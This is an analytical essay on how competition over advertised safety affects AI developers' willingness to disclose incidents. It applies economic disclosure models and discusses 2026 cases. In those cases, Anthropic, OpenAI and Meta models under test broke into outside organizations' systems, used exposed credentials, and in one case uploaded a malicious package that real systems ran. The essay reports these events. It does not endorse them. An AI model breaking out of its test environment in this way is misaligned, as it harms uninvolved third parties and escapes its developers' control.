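# Does competing on advertised safety make AI developers more or less willing to disclose incidents?

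## What a company weighs when it decides whether to disclose

AI developers increasingly advertise safety along with capability, telling customers, governments and prospective staff that their systems are safe, or at least safer than a rival's. When one of those systems does something it should not, the developer is often the first to know, and sometimes the only one, and must decide whether to disclose it. Competition over safety could make disclosure more or less likely. A company may disclose an incident because it expects a rival, a reporter or a victim to expose it anyway, and because it thinks buyers will reward candor. It may also keep quiet because each failure it admits contradicts its advertising.

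Companies have both disclosed and withheld damaging incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) publicly describes how the company's Claude models broke into the real systems of three outside organizations during security tests. The two organizations Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the break-ins. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company, issued a press statement that omitted that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Its leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October 2023, according to a review Cruise later released, but the company did not update the statement. Cruise also admitted giving federal road-safety investigators a false record, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

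Whether a company disclosed an incident is a separate question from how fully and quickly it did so, and from what prompted it. Anthropic went public a week after it began looking through its records. It began looking because two days before that, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, had announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Even a prompt and detailed disclosure can happen only because another company disclosed first.

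### What counts as an incident, and as advertising

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. In Anthropic's tests, a misconfiguration left machines connected to the internet when they should have been offline. A test run in which a Claude model used that connection to break into a company's systems was an incident. A run in which the model reached the open internet but damaged nothing would also be an incident, because the developer had meant to keep it offline. A run in which the model never used the connection would be a near miss.

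Definitions of an AI incident differ. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) use "AI incident" only for events that lead to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too, but note that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Under the OECD's definition, a developer whose model escaped a test environment without causing harm could truthfully say that it had had no incidents.

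Advertised safety means a company's public claims that its product or conduct is safe, or safer than a rival's. Safety competition is rivalry in which companies try to win customers, staff or permissions (a license to run driverless cars, for example) by appearing safer than the others. Anthropic made such claims at the end of the post in which it admitted its three incidents. It commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own case differed: it had found the incidents through its own review, its models had gone through an open connection whereas OpenAI's had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out, and its most recent model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison between models. Because the post both admitted incidents and advertised safety, it is hard to tell from the text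 alone how much the company gave up by publishing it.

### Whom the company tells, and how much

Disclosure is a company's own release of information about an incident, whether to the public, a regulator, the injured party or other developers. An injured party needs to know quickly so it can change its passwords and check for damage. A regulator may be able to order changes. Other developers can look for the same fault in their own systems, and customers among the public can take their business elsewhere.

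A company can be open with one audience but not another, so it matters which audience a claim of openness refers to. Anthropic notified its testing partner and began contacting the three affected organizations on 27 July 2026, three days before it told the public. After Meta acknowledged in August that one of its models had also hacked an outside company during a test, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask when Meta had told the affected organizations, whether it had notified any federal agency and with what information, and, if any of its models had gained unauthorized access before, why Meta had not disclosed it.

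Safety competition probably complicates disclosure to other developers more than any other kind, because a rival can use the information both to fix its own systems and to win a sale. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way around part of this problem. Developers would share details of how they build and train their models only with government. They would report incidents, including near misses, to government, independent experts and other developers, but a developer would receive others' reports only if it contributed its own. This rule would stop companies from learning from others' failures while hiding their own, although a participant could still use what it learned to win sales from a rival.

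Companies also vary in how much they disclose and when. Full disclosure tells the audience everything the company knows that they need to judge the event. Partial disclosure leaves out something that matters, and delayed disclosure comes well after the company knew. One incident can involve all three in turn. OpenAI published what it called preliminary findings on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. A week later, OpenAI added that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. It published a technical report on 26 August in which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it acknowledged that it had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

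A company's account of an incident can be partial because the investigation is unfinished or because the company has decided to leave out something it knows, as Cruise did. Outsiders may be unable to tell which at the time. In a short first statement, Meta said a model had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. The technology publication The Information, citing sources, gave more detail. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) relayed its report that the model had altered the internal environment of the company it breached. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. A company can reasonably say this when it does not yet know what happened, but the same promise can also let it delay disclosing what it already knows.

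### Why outsiders often see nothing

A company can stay silent about an incident only if nobody else is likely to notice it, and outsiders often can't see incidents at AI developers. Many happen in internal testing, before the model has customers who could complain, and the company owns the logs of what the model did. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. Leading developers also run internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so the models that could do the most damage may also be the hardest for outsiders to examine.

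A search through 141,006 test runs turned up Anthropic's three incidents, the earliest of which had happened in April, about three months before anyone recognized it. An incident can also leave public traces without revealing its source. In one test, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package, but the removal did not reveal that an AI model under test had written it. Anthropic later told PyPI's staff about the incident.

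The exceptions are incidents discovered by someone other than the company responsible. Hugging Face caught the intrusion into its own servers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, an outside tester of AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Robotaxi companies are in a different position because their cars crash on public streets in front of witnesses.

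### A rule for the decision

Kaplow and Shavell (1991) modeled the core of this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, where people who have committed a harmful act can report it to the authorities. A person who reports always pays a sanction r, while a person who keeps quiet pays a sanction s only if the authorities examine them, which happens with probability p. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will report if and only if r is no more than p times s. If s is 100 and p is 30%, for example, silence costs 30 on average, so that person will report if r is 30 or less.

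The same logic fits a company that has an incident on its hands, although customers and investors hand out many of the penalties and nobody sets them in advance. Suppose that the company is deciding whether to disclose the incident to the public. It has four quantities to consider:

- L is the loss if the incident becomes known, whoever reveals it: canceled contracts, legal claims, staff who leave.
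- B is the candor reward, meaning what the company gains in trust, sales or leniency by disclosing the incident itself.
- p is the chance of outside discovery.
- K is the concealment penalty, the extra loss the company suffers, beyond L, when someone finds out that it hid the incident.

A company that discloses loses L − B for certain. A company that stays silent loses nothing if nobody finds out and L + K if somebody does, so its expected loss is p(L + K). Disclosure is the cheaper course when L − B is smaller than p(L + K), which rearranges to:

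p > (L − B)/(L + K)

In Kaplow and Shavell's notation, L − B is r and L + K is s. The fraction on the right is a threshold, and the lower it is, the less likely discovery has to be for a company to disclose. With no candor reward or concealment penalty, the threshold is 1 and the company never has a reason to disclose. If the candor reward is as large as the loss, the threshold is zero and any chance of discovery is enough.

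In a hypothetical case where L is $40 million, B is zero and K is $60 million, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.40. A company that puts the chance of outside discovery at 45% should disclose, because silence would cost it $45 million on average and disclosure would cost $40 million.

Now suppose the company has spent heavily on advertising its safety. An incident embarrasses it more, so L doubles to 80, and hiding an incident looks worse too, so K rises to 80. The threshold becomes 80/160, or 0.50, and the company, still facing a 45% chance of discovery, does better by keeping quiet. If K rises to 240 instead, because buyers are far angrier about hypocrisy than about the failure itself, the threshold drops to 80/320, or 0.25. If K is 80 but buyers reward candor with a benefit worth 20, the threshold is 60/160, or 0.375.

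| L | B | K | Threshold for p | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of silence at p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.40 | 40 | 45 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 0.50 | 80 | 72 |
| 80 | 0 | 240 | 0.25 | 80 | 144 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.375 | 60 | 72 |

In the row with the threshold of 0.50, advertising has raised the concealment penalty from 60 to 80, yet the company has become less willing to disclose. When B is zero, the threshold depends only on the ratio of K to L, so doubling the loss from the failure to 80 and the concealment penalty to 120 would have left it at 0.40. Advertising safety therefore makes a company more willing to disclose only if the penalty for being caught hiding a failure grows proportionally faster than the loss from the failure itself, or if something else makes up the difference, such as a candor reward or a higher chance of discovery.

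The dispute about safety competition is therefore about how far it changes p, B, L and K. It seems clearly to raise L. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* …, quotes the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead as saying that, after the summer's incidents, security was becoming a more important criterion for companies choosing technology partners. That is one analyst's opinion, but it is what we would expect if failures had become more expensive. L may also depend on which other companies have already disclosed incidents. Meta's spokesperson told Osmonbekov that its model had behaved much as other companies' models had, a comparison OpenAI could not make when it disclosed.

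The other three quantities are more open to argument. K depends on whether buyers, investors and courts treat a company that hid a failure much more harshly than one that only failed. Reporting laws can raise K regardless of how the market reacts. Kaplow and Shavell cite a US statute that punishes a company for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release. B depends on whether buyers read a disclosure as a sign of care or as a sign that the product fails. p may rise if competitors with something to gain look for each other's failures, and in the example above a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 would be enough to bring the silent company back over its threshold of 0.50. A company under the same pressure might instead restrict who can see its logs, which would lower p.

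### Where the rule stops

The rule applies only to incidents that the company knows about. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. The incident dated from January, but nobody discovered it until August, so Anthropic could not have decided whether to disclose it before then. Companies also choose how thoroughly to search, and a company that expects to prefer silence has less reason to search at all. Safety competition could therefore affect disclosure before the rule applies, by making companies more or less eager to inspect their own records.

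The rule also treats each loss as happening only once. In practice, a disclosure tends to bring further questions. In her letter to Meta, Blunt Rochester asked for complete transcripts of the test runs, a time-stamped account of events and details of any earlier incidents. A company with other failures in its files therefore has to consider the risk that those will come out too. But a record of candor might make people more likely to believe the company next time. The rule also assumes that a company loses nothing by staying silent if the incident is never discovered. It would lose something under unraveling, the chain of inference by which people read silence as bad news until almost everyone discloses.

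Aversion to risk can also favor disclosure because, as Kaplow and Shavell point out, people who report themselves swap an uncertain penalty for a certain one. A company that could not survive a loss of 320 might reasonably disclose at a cost of 80, even if it put the chance of discovery at only 20%, which would make its expected loss from silence 64.

Finally, the rule covers only two choices, publishing everything now or never saying anything. Most real decisions involve partial or late disclosure. A company might tell the injured party but not the public, or issue a short statement and promise more later. These choices also change the quantities in the rule. Telling the injured party raises p for the public, because the injured party might talk. Waiting gives the company time to check its facts, but someone else may disclose the incident first. A partial account may limit the immediate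 damage, but if it omits something the company knew, the company has already taken part of the loss and can still incur the concealment penalty when the rest comes out.

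## The case that safety competition brings incidents into the open

In the early 1980s, economists explained why a company might publish bad news about itself even when no law required it to and nobody else was likely to find out. If buyers treat a silent company as badly as one with a terrible record, any company with a better record gains by publishing it. The case that safety competition brings incidents into the open builds on this argument by adding rivals, who can expose what a company leaves out and whose own disclosures change what buyers infer from other companies' silence.

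### How unraveling works

Suppose five companies sell similar AI systems and had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents over the past year. Buyers know this spread, but not which company had how many, and they pay more for a system with fewer incidents. If all five companies keep quiet, buyers can only assume that each had the average of 2. This makes the companies with 0 and 1 look worse than they are, so both publish their figures. Buyers then know that the three silent companies average 3 incidents, which gives the company with 2 a reason to publish. Once it does, the remaining two average 3.5, so the company with 3 has the same reason.

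| Round | Incidents at the silent companies | What buyers assume of each | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | The companies with 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | The company with 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | The company with 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Nobody |

By the fourth round, buyers can work out the last company's figure without a report. Buyers who foresee this process, called unraveling, will assume from the start that any silent company had 4 incidents, and every company with fewer than 4 will then disclose immediately.

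In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. A seller with three apples in the box could truthfully promise at least three, so buyers can assume that a seller who promises nothing has an empty box. A promise of "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer announced that it had had "no more than three" incidents, buyers would assume three.

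Unraveling doesn't depend on competition. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that good sellers in a competitive market would disclose to stand apart from bad ones, and showed that even a monopolist would disclose everything to buyers who reasoned this way. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesperson who can withhold any data about a product but cannot misstate it. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesperson withholds only very unfavorable information, so the salesperson can do no better than disclose everything. If the conditions for unraveling held perfectly, AI developers would disclose their incidents whether or not they competed over safety. Competition matters because the conditions hold only in part, and rivals might partly compensate for those that don't hold.

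Even partial suspicion can change a company's decision. The rule in the previous section assumed that silence costs nothing if nobody discovers the incident. Let u be what a silent company loses in that case because buyers suspect it anyway. Its expected loss from silence becomes p(L + K) + (1 − p)u, and disclosure is cheaper when:

p > (L − B − u)/(L + K − u)

In the earlier example with L and K both at 80 and no candor reward, the threshold was 0.50, so a company facing a 45% chance of discovery kept quiet. If suspicion causes the company a loss of 20 (u = 20), the threshold falls to 60/140, or about 0.43, and the company does better by disclosing. Under complete unraveling, u is as large as L − B, so the threshold is zero.

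### What unraveling needs

Buyers have to know that there is something to disclose. In Grossman's example, they know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that this kind of assumption can be extreme. Buyers in the model can check both the facts a seller reports and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Buyers of AI systems usually can't do that, so a developer with no incidents looks the same to them as one that has hidden incidents or never searched its logs for them.

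Somebody also has to be able to verify the facts. Grossman points out that patients can check a doctor's statement of how many malpractice suits he faces, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague for anyone to check. Safety advertising includes both kinds of claim. A dated list of incidents that names the affected organizations can be checked, like the number of lawsuits. A claim to sell the safest model on the market is as vague as the doctor's boast, so buyers can infer little from a rival's failure to make it.

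Grossman found that when buyers can't verify quality but can easily see a breakdown, the seller can offer a warranty instead, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than a full one. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for incidents, and customers could treat a refusal as a warning. This would help with failures that customers experience themselves, but much less with a break-in during internal testing, when the injured party may have no contract with the developer.

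Finally, Grossman's argument covers only disclosures that cost almost nothing to make and to check. An incident report takes staff time and can invite lawsuits, and a company will stay silent if the report would cost more than the company would gain from buyers' better opinion of it.

### What a rival adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, extended the argument to several parties competing to influence the same decision. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize the central result. If at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is, then full revelation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Two AI developers competing for the same customers seem to fit this well, since each would like customers to know about its own clean record and the other's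 failures. Buyers also don't need to work out what a developer's silence implies if a competitor is ready to tell them.

But a rival that wants the truth known also needs a way to show it. Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate this with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company chooses whether to let patients find out if its own drug works for them.

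If neither company reveals whether its drug works, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because the news about a drug is usually bad. If both do, each sells to 34%. Both would gain if both were open, but each sells more by staying quiet whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. The result changes if each company can also reveal whether the other's drug works. A company that does this while its rival stays quiet sells to 40% of patients instead of 25%, so both have a reason to do it, and patients learn everything. Competition is equally strong in both versions, which differ in whether the companies can produce evidence about each other's products.

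In practice, a rival may have only some of the evidence. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, model this with an agent who chooses a project and a challenger who wants observers to think badly of the result. Before observers learn the outcome, the agent and the challenger may each obtain proof of it, which they can show or withhold. The agent shows proof if the outcome is better than observers would assume if they saw none, and the challenger shows proof if it is worse.

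In a simple example, a project is worth either 6 or 0, with equal chances, and an agent obtains proof of its value half the time. Without a challenger, observers who see no proof should expect a value of 2, because bad results always stay hidden and good ones stay hidden only half the time. If a challenger also obtains proof half the time, half the bad results come out, and observers who still see no proof should expect a value of 3. The challenger exposes some failures, but it also makes observers less suspicious when no proof appears.

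In this example the agent still withholds every bad result, and the extra information comes from outside discovery. Observers draw the same conclusion from proof of a failure regardless of who produces it, so the agent gains nothing by disclosing it first. A penalty for concealment or a reward for candor would change that, because publishing a failure would then harm the company less than having a rival publish it. The strong form of the case for competition therefore needs both a rival and such an incentive.

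A challenger can also affect how many failures there are to hide. Ben-Porath and colleagues compare a safe project that is certain to be worth 4 with the gamble on 6 or 0, which is worth 3 on average. Suppose there is no challenger, the agent cares only about what observers believe, and observers expect the safe project. An agent who obtains proof half the time would gain by secretly taking the gamble, because it could show a 6 and hide a 0. Observers' estimate of the outcome would then average 4.5 instead of 4. Since observers can foresee this, the agent ends up taking the gamble and getting credit for only 3 on average.

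The agent chooses the best project if the challenger is exactly as likely as the agent to have proof, but becomes too cautious if the challenger is more likely to have it. AI developers usually know far more about their own incidents than their rivals do, which on this theory makes them prone to take too much risk. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the worst possible result for the agent improves steadily as the less informed side gets better evidence, so rivals might do some good even if they could discover only a minority of each other's incidents.

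### How one revelation prompts others

News of a rival's failure may put pressure on a company to disclose its own incidents if it leads buyers to think worse of the whole industry. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) models this for companies listed on the stock market. Investors don't know whether a company's managers have learned anything yet, so managers with bad news can pretend to have no news. Later, public news arrives that bears on the prospects of that company and others. If it is bad enough, it can trigger immediate disclosure by companies that had been keeping quiet, whereas good public news slows disclosure.

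Suppose a developer has had two incidents, and buyers assume that any silent developer has had one. The developer stays silent because disclosure would make it look worse. Then a competitor admits to a serious failure, and buyers conclude that such failures are common and now assume that a silent developer has had three. The developer with two incidents now looks better if it discloses them. A developer with five still looks better if it stays silent, so a run of disclosures may come from companies with middling records while those with the worst records disclose nothing.

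Timing also matters, because a company can't take a disclosure back. In a summary of the paper under the same title, Acharya compares the decision to a financial option. A company that discloses moderately good news today gives up the chance that good public news will raise its share price further tomorrow. Companies may therefore disclose nothing voluntarily while they wait for outside news, which Acharya calls an "information blackout". This suggests that AI developers might stop disclosing voluntarily ahead of, say, a government report on the safety of the industry's models, and disclose afterwards only if the report was bad.

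Two conditions limit how far the theory applies to AI incidents. First, the outside news must also reflect on the silent company. If buyers blame a rival's failure on that rival's carelessness, they may move their business to a competitor that has said nothing, which gives that competitor less reason to speak. Second, bad announcements cluster in the model only when companies could have disclosed their own information before the outside news arrived. A developer that finds its own incident only because a rival's announcement made it look, as Anthropic did in July 2026, had nothing to disclose earlier, so the model does not describe its behavior. Competition may still have influenced the decision to search, but that is separate from the decision to disclose.

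In theory, outsiders who investigate a company can either increase or reduce what it voluntarily discloses. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, modeled a company whose information may also come out through a third party, such as a financial analyst. In their model, having more analysts leads the company to disclose less if the analysts mostly discover things it already knows, which economists call crowding out, and to disclose more if they mostly discover things it doesn't know, which is called crowding in.

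What outsiders publish can make a developer more or less willing to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer knows of an incident or some other relevant fact. If outsiders publish half of what the developer knows and nothing else, they publish in 25 cases out of 100. The developer knows something in only 25 of the other 75, or one in three, so buyers have less reason to suspect it when outsiders are silent, and keeping quiet does it less harm. Now suppose that outsiders instead publish in half of the cases where the developer knows nothing, and in no others. They are again silent in 75 cases, but the developer knows something in 50 of them, or two in three. Buyers then have more reason to suspect a developer that keeps quiet, so it has more reason to disclose.

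A journalist with a source inside the company mostly learns what the company already knows, so by this reasoning more such reporting would tend to reduce the company's own disclosures. Outside organizations that detect break-ins the developer has missed would tend to increase them. This complicates the previous section's rule that a higher chance of discovery can only push a company toward disclosure. It still does so through the concealment penalty, but it can also make silence look more innocent, which may weaken that push. Frenkel and colleagues find that more coverage always improves the overall quality of public information, even when companies disclose less. Both kinds of outside investigation are therefore welcome if the main concern is whether the public learns of incidents, but judging whether companies are becoming more candid requires checking who published first.

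### The race to the top

Anthropic makes the industry's version of the argument, and has listed "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its company values. The idea is that when a developer that sells well publicly adopts a costly safety practice, some customers, staff and governments come to prefer that developer for it, and rivals copy the practice to avoid losing them. Over time, buyers expect the practice from every developer and notice when it is missing.

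The best-known example is the spread of safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. Competition may well have contributed, but governments were also asking developers for such policies at the time, so we can't tell how much from the sequence alone.

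If incident reports spread in the same way, the race to the top would make buyers aware that they can ask for them, which unraveling does not do. Buyers who have never seen an incident report may not think to request one. Once one developer publishes its incidents and details how it searched for them, buyers know that developers keep such records and can ask the others for theirs, and a refusal would then look more suspicious than it did before.

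Some theoretical work also suggests that competition raises spending on safety, which is a separate question from disclosure. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a single developer that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, but the developer may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of what it spends. The paper covers everyday errors rather than catastrophic risks, and its main model leaves out rivalry between developers. It supports the race to the top by giving a reason to think that business customers would care about safety, and so might ask about incidents before they buy.

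Critics reply that such a race rewards companies for looking safe. Ben-Porath and colleagues make this worry precise, although they don't discuss AI. In a variant of their model without a challenger, an agent chooses among projects that differ in how likely they are to produce evidence the agent can show. Suppose a developer puts one fifth of its weight on how safe its product is and four fifths on how safe observers believe it to be. One safety measure is worth 10 but produces nothing to show. Another is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, and always produces a result the developer can publish. If observers expect the second measure and see no published result, they will assume the result was 0. The first measure would then be worth only 2 to the developer (a fifth of 10), while the second would be worth 3 on average. The developer can therefore end up choosing the measure that does less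 good because its results can be published.

Competition on safety brings incidents into the open only if buyers see a detailed incident report as one mark of a safe developer. In that case, even a company that cares only about appearances will publish its incidents, and the public will learn about them despite the company's poor motives. If buyers instead see a clean record as the mark of a safe developer, the same company will try to keep its record looking clean.

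### The premises that need evidence

The case depends on rivals being able to find and prove each other's failures. They need proof because buyers have good reason to doubt a competitor's accusation. AI developers can test one another's released models, but they may not be able to see incidents in each other's internal testing. For those incidents, they are closer to the drug companies that could reveal only whether their own drugs worked.

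Rivals also have to be willing to publish what they find. A developer that exposes a competitor risks being exposed in return. In the drug example, both companies still do better when they expose each other than when both stay silent. Each gets 34% of patients instead of 25%, because exposure brings in wary patients who would otherwise have bought nothing. If news of AI incidents mostly scared buyers away from AI, two developers could do better by keeping quiet about each other's incidents.

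The remaining premise is that buyers reward candor, or at least punish silence. For unraveling to occur, they only have to think worse of a company that says nothing than of one that reports a modest number of incidents, even if they don't admire the second company for reporting. If buyers instead assume that silent companies have had no incidents, the first developer to report would look less safe than its competitors. It would then need a substantial reward for candor, or a real fear of discovery, to have reason to report.

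## The case that safety competition pushes incidents out of sight

Unraveling happens when each company's disclosure makes the silent ones look worse, which pushes them to disclose too. It stops before it reaches the companies with the worst records if buyers can't tell whether a silent developer is hiding incidents or never looked for any. People who expect safety competition to hide incidents think it makes this problem worse, because advertising safety makes each incident more embarrassing to admit and so makes it riskier to look for one.

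### How a bad record hides among unknown ones

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers hold back information that would move their company's share price, such as earnings forecasts, because investors can't be sure the manager has any. Investors therefore mark a silent company down by less than bad news would justify.

Suppose that 100 AI developers had between 0 and 4 incidents last year, with 20 developers at each number. Half the developers at each number have searched their logs and know how many they had, and the other half haven't searched. Buyers know all this, but not which developers have searched. The developers that know they had 0, 1 or 2 incidents publish. That leaves 70 silent developers: 50 that haven't searched and had 2 incidents on average, 10 that know they had 3, and 10 that know they had 4. Together they had 170 incidents, so buyers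 assume each had about 2.43, and a developer that knows it had 3 looks better if it says nothing.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, state the general condition. If s is what buyers assume of a silent company and q is the share of silent companies that don't know their own figure, then:

s = q × (average of all companies) + (1 − q) × (average of those hiding a figure of s or worse)

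In the example q is 50/70, the average of all companies is 2 and the average of those hiding a figure is 3.5, which gives 2.43. Companies with bad records can, in Polinsky and Shavell's phrase, "ride on the coattails" of companies that don't know theirs. The benefit shrinks as more developers search:

| Developers that have searched | Figures published | Figures hidden | What buyers assume of a silent developer |
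|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 2.43 |
| 90 of 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3.29 |
| 100 of 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The best reply to Dye's argument is therefore that a company with detailed logs will find it hard to claim ignorance, especially once its competitors have announced their own searches. But a developer with a bad record can still gain by leaving buyers unsure whether it has searched. Developers that haven't searched would like to prove it, because buyers assume they average 2.43 incidents when they actually average 2. Polinsky and Shavell assume that such developers can't prove it, since a private auditor can't establish what a company doesn't know. A government has a better chance because it can compel testimony under oath.

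Unraveling can also stop when disclosure itself hurts a company, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 (cited in Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash*, 2011). In the previous section's example, five companies had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents, and each knows its own figure. If publishing a report hurts a company as much as raising buyers' estimate of its incidents by 1.2 would, the companies with 0 and 1 publish and the other three don't. Buyers then assume that the silent companies had 3 each. Publishing would lower buyers' estimate for the company with 2 by only 1, which is too little to make up for the harm.

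Reporting an incident probably takes a trivial amount of a frontier developer's staff time. The larger risk is that rivals and attackers could exploit the technical detail. A developer can often admit an incident without that detail, so this risk explains partial disclosure better than it explains no disclosure.

A developer may also stay silent because buyers don't know that a kind of failure exists. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist, some of whose customers have never thought about a product's possible adverse effects. The more such customers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose, because disclosure would alert them. Before July 2026, probably few buyers of AI systems had considered that a model under test might break into another company's servers. The first developer to report such a break-in had to introduce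 customers to the risk as well as admit to the event. Later developers didn't have to introduce the risk, so this reason for silence should have weakened.

### The choice not to look

The example above took as given which developers had searched, but a developer's decision to search depends on what it would be required to do with the results. Polinsky and Shavell compare companies that must publish whatever they learn about their products' risks with companies that may withhold it.

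Suppose a developer's profit is (10 − h)² million dollars, where h is the number of incidents buyers expect it to have had. (Profit takes this form in Polinsky and Shavell's model when demand follows a straight line.) The developer is equally likely to have had 0 incidents or 4. It earns $100 million if buyers believe it had none, $36 million if they believe it had 4, and $64 million if they expect the average of 2.

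If the developer must publish what it finds, searching yields a profit of either $100 million or $36 million, an average of $68 million. Without searching, it earns $64 million, because buyers know that a silent developer hasn't looked. Searching is worthwhile only if it costs less than $4 million.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers think that half of all developers search, they will assume that a silent developer has had about 2.67 incidents, and it will make a profit of about $54 million. A developer that searches makes $100 million after a good result and, by staying silent, $54 million after a bad one, for an average of $77 million. Searching is therefore worth up to $23 million, almost six times as much as when the developer must disclose the result. A search costing $10 million would go ahead only under the voluntary rule.

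Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. A duty to disclose reveals everything companies know, but companies then know less. Their model concerns a legal duty, but safety competition could create a similar one. A developer loses the option of hiding a bad result if it has promised its customers to publish every incident, or if its customers would leave on learning of a cover-up. The penalty for concealment applies only to a company that knew about the incident, so a company can avoid it by not finding out.

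*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) shows that the same thing can happen when enforcement is imperfect. In its example, a drug company decides how much to spend on testing a product and may hide a negative trial, at the risk of being fined if an agency, whistleblower, lawsuit or journalist exposes it. Under stricter enforcement, the company hides fewer results but also tests less. One reason is the fine. The other is that when inspectors are good at finding hidden results and find none, the public thinks better of the company. A company that never ran a test also gets this benefit, so it has less reason to run one.

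A developer has many ways to search less thoroughly for incidents without deciding to hide anything. It could search the cybersecurity tests and skip the coding ones, look for completed break-ins and ignore attempts, or delete old logs on a schedule. Anthropic's wider scan found an incident that its first search had missed, which suggests that the scope of a search can matter as much as the decision to search. A developer might also prefer a review that ends in "no serious incidents" to one that ends in a count. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to generate about their products, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market.

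There are good replies to this argument. A developer that finds a break-in can fix the fault, warn the victim and prevent a worse incident later, but Polinsky and Shavell's main model leaves out such benefits of searching. When they consider customers who could protect themselves if they knew the risk, companies have more reason to search and disclose, though not enough to reveal the worst results. They also find that the problem disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was. Customers who know they will be compensated don't need to know the risk, so the company has no reason to avoid learning it. Strict liability works less well for AI developers if customers expect harms that nobody could fully compensate.

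Less searching might even be an improvement in some markets. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society does better to require sellers to disclose. Shavell distinguishes information that can raise the value of what is for sale from mere foreknowledge, where a seller wastes money to learn sooner what everyone will learn later. Incident logs seem closer to the first kind, because developers can use what they learn from them to prevent harm, so it matters more if developers search them less.

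Outsiders could also reward companies for investigating incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major AI claim. This would give a company a reason to investigate an incident that had already led to a claim, but not to look for ones nobody had noticed. The paper also proposes a voluntary incident database modeled on the US system for reporting aviation safety problems. Its entries would be anonymized, so a developer could contribute without contradicting its advertising.

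### What the fear of hypocrisy does

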